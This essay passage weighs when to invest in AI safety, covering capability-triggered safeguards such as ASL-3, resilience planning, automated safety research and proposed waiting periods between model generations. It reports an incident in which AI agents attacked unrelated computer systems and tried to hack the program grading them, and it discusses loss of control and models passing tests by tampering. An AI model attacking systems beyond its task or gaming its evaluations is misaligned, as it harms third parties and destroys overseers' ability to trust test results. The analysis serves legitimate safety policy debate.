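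A possible reply is that AI spreads through society much more slowly than it improves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that in some areas where safety matters, practice lags decades behind invention. One reason is that testing before release can miss serious faults. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This is a good reason to expect hospitals to adopt AI slowly, but it's less reassuring about misuse, because attackers don't need a hospital's approval to use AI.

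So the case for starting early is strong for the slow work of protecting infrastructure. It is weaker for the detailed design of safeguards inside future models, where an early start may produce something like Szilárd's patent.

### Waiting until the danger takes shape

That patent and the computer chips that companies didn't need to replace before 2000 are two of the better arguments for waiting. Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and now wants to slow AI down, says that doing so made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

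Amodei has a commercial interest in this view, since his company was selling AI in 2023. He was also working on AI risks by 2016, so he can hardly think that all early research was useless. But he is right that researchers now get much better feedback. In 2013 they had nothing resembling the systems they were worried about. Now they can give a real model a task, watch it misbehave, change its training and try again.

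They also learn from accidents. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He estimates that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over much of the internet's infrastructure. Even if his estimate is wrong, the incident is a kind of warning that Szilárd never got.

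It is harder to know whether lessons from current models will apply to much stronger ones. The precedents are mixed. The change that stabilised the MERS spike also worked on the COVID-19 virus, but tecovirimat protected monkeys and had no measurable benefit for mpox patients. Lazar argues that work done in advance is justified within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. He thinks even transformative AI is probably within it, because it will probably resemble today's systems and come from the same companies, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

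Unlike asteroids, AI systems may try to interfere with how they are tested. The agents in the incident also tried to hack the program that was grading them, whereas the bomber crews at Biggin Hill had no reason to make the controllers look better than they were. If a model can tamper with a test, a good result may mean that it is safe or that it has learned to pass, so more feedback is an advantage only if people can still trust it.

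Uncertainty about the right method is also a poor reason to delay funding. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers. Under the rules he tested, committing computing power to safety before anyone knows which safety technology will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes the AI more capable. That exception matters because a technique that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety, and concentrating it early, reduces the chance to 51 per cent. These figures depend on his assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured.

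By late 2026, the argument for waiting no longer gives much reason to delay experiments on existing models, but it still gives some reason to delay writing detailed rules for far more capable systems.

### Building general capacity first

Bernardi and colleagues made an influential case for general capacity in 2024. They distinguish changing which AI capabilities exist or spread from adaptation, which means changing the rest of society so that a given capability does less harm. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, to protect itself from criminals who use AI to write emails that trick staff into revealing secrets, a company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell what is real (remedy).

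Society would have to keep doing this as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating that cycle, which makes it more like a vaccine platform than a stockpile.

Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has since committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, with alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI transforms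 society. They were launching a research organisation in this area, so they had a reason to stress the neglect. But committing money does not by itself create capacity, as the vaccine factory in Baltimore showed.

An alternative is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls were enormously costly and were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. AI is more like this, since each capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Her argument against permanent restrictions is convincing, and it strengthens the case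 for general capacity.

But Toner says her argument doesn't cover losing control of AI systems. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but have no experience with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their scheme to AI systems that gradually take over important decisions. One of their remedies is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, as competition authorities break up companies. This would work only while people can still overrule the systems. A country can recover from a cyberattack and do better next time, but Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* describes losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI as a mistake people can make only once.

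This partly reverses the 2013 objection, which favoured institutions over narrow technical work. That preference still seems right for misuse, but for loss of control, alignment may be the one narrow countermeasure that general capacity can't replace. Nerve agents posed the same problem, because no platform is fast enough to deal with them.

80,000 Hours' advice to start building expertise and institutions early was good for people who had decades. The organisation imagines a memo in 2050 announcing that smarter-than-human AI will arrive within five years. Someone who believes in 2026 that such AI is at most five years away should build only the capacity that will be ready in time, for example by training officials who already have the right contacts.

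### Leaving the work to later AI tools

Defenders have often gained by waiting for better tools. Software for finding dates in old programs improved greatly in the late 1990s, electronic detectors made asteroid searches cheaper, and in 2026 an AI model found a weakness in the signature scheme HAWK within days. If AI will soon do safety research faster than people, some of the work people do now will prove barely worth doing.

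Suppose a safety project would take a team 24 months with today's tools, and in nine months new tools will make the team four times as fast. A team that starts now has 15 months of work left when the tools arrive, finishes it in under four, and is done in month 13. A team that waits for the tools does all the work in six months and finishes in month 15, so starting nine months early saves about two months. But if the tools turn out not to help with this kind of work, the early team finishes in month 24 and the other in month 33, so waiting delays the project by the full nine months.

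It therefore matters which kinds of work the tools will be good at. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward success. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar gap, with expert reviewers rejecting the papers AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research.

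The gap may close, but for now it is a reason to start early on choosing research questions, designing tests and deciding what would count as evidence of safety. People can leave more of the programming and the search for known kinds of flaw until later.

The date-finding software of the 1990s could not make 2000 arrive sooner, but tools for AI research speed up the threat as well as the defence. According to METR's October 2026 assessment of progress at Anthropic, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Safety research would also have to double its speed to keep the same pace relative to capabilities. It may speed up less, because its results are harder to check, and would then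 fall further behind.

The other weak premise is that the later tools can be trusted. Programmers had no reason to suspect a date-finding program of trying to make the repairs fail, but researchers cannot assume the same of AI systems. Todd argues that before automation takes off, people need confidence in the AI systems they have at that point, because those systems will build and align the next generation. He also recommends preparing to use them by securing computing power, access to models and money that researchers could deploy at short notice. Leaving work to later tools therefore still requires a good deal of work beforehand.

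### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Several AI companies have tried to avoid choosing between starting early and waiting by deciding in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. The rules for asteroid warnings work in much the same way.

Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the level a model required. One threshold for the third level, ASL-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

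In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included tighter security to make the model harder for outsiders to steal, and automatic filters to block help with such weapons. Anthropic could switch them on at release because it had developed them beforehand. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks that July, when it released an agent version of ChatGPT.

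This was a good use of a trigger. Proof of the danger might have come only from an attack, and the filters covered a narrow range of subjects, so most customers lost little. But nobody can say how much harm the filters prevented. The preparedness paradox applies here as it does to the gas masks, and unlike with asteroid 2024 YR4, a few more weeks of observation didn't settle whether the danger was real.

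Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections on its later flagship models of 2025, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe if less careful competitors carried on. Joliot-Curie's group had similar doubts about Szilárd's pact. A company can apply a filter whatever its competitors do, but pausing alone is much harder.

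Thresholds have also become harder to measure. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model that surprised Cotra had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November. That is as long as the entire lead time in the earlier example. METR has since added longer tasks, but the models keep improving.

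Outsiders can't easily check the companies' judgements either. METR had unusually good access for its October assessment of Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

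Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure will tend to decide the doubtful cases. That is a serious problem for any trigger that requires proof of safety, but less of a problem for one like ASL-3, where doubt was enough to bring in the safeguards.

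Todd also thinks thresholds are useful because people get used to capabilities that would have alarmed them two years earlier. A threshold set in advance helps them notice when a model has crossed it. This helps less if whoever set the threshold later changes it, as Anthropic's change of policy shows can happen.

### Making the threat wait

AI companies can delay their own technology, so defenders have an option that was missing from most of the precedents. Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, for example, or the arrival of an asteroid.

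In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring a waiting period between generations of AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Someone would have to judge whether a model is significantly better, but not whether it is dangerous, which avoids some of the problems with thresholds. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

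Two estimates suggest that the gain would be small. Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculated the delay to two milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

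| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. Still, Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and four months is well short of that. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations separate the start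 of rapid self-improvement from the critical level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Lifland nevertheless welcomes the experiment as practice. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time alignment needs. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The eight cases cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on how hard alignment is.

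The cases offer some support for working out the details of a slowdown before anyone is ready to adopt one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one. Breit's successful controls on publication in 1940 resembled the plan that had failed for Szilárd a year earlier.
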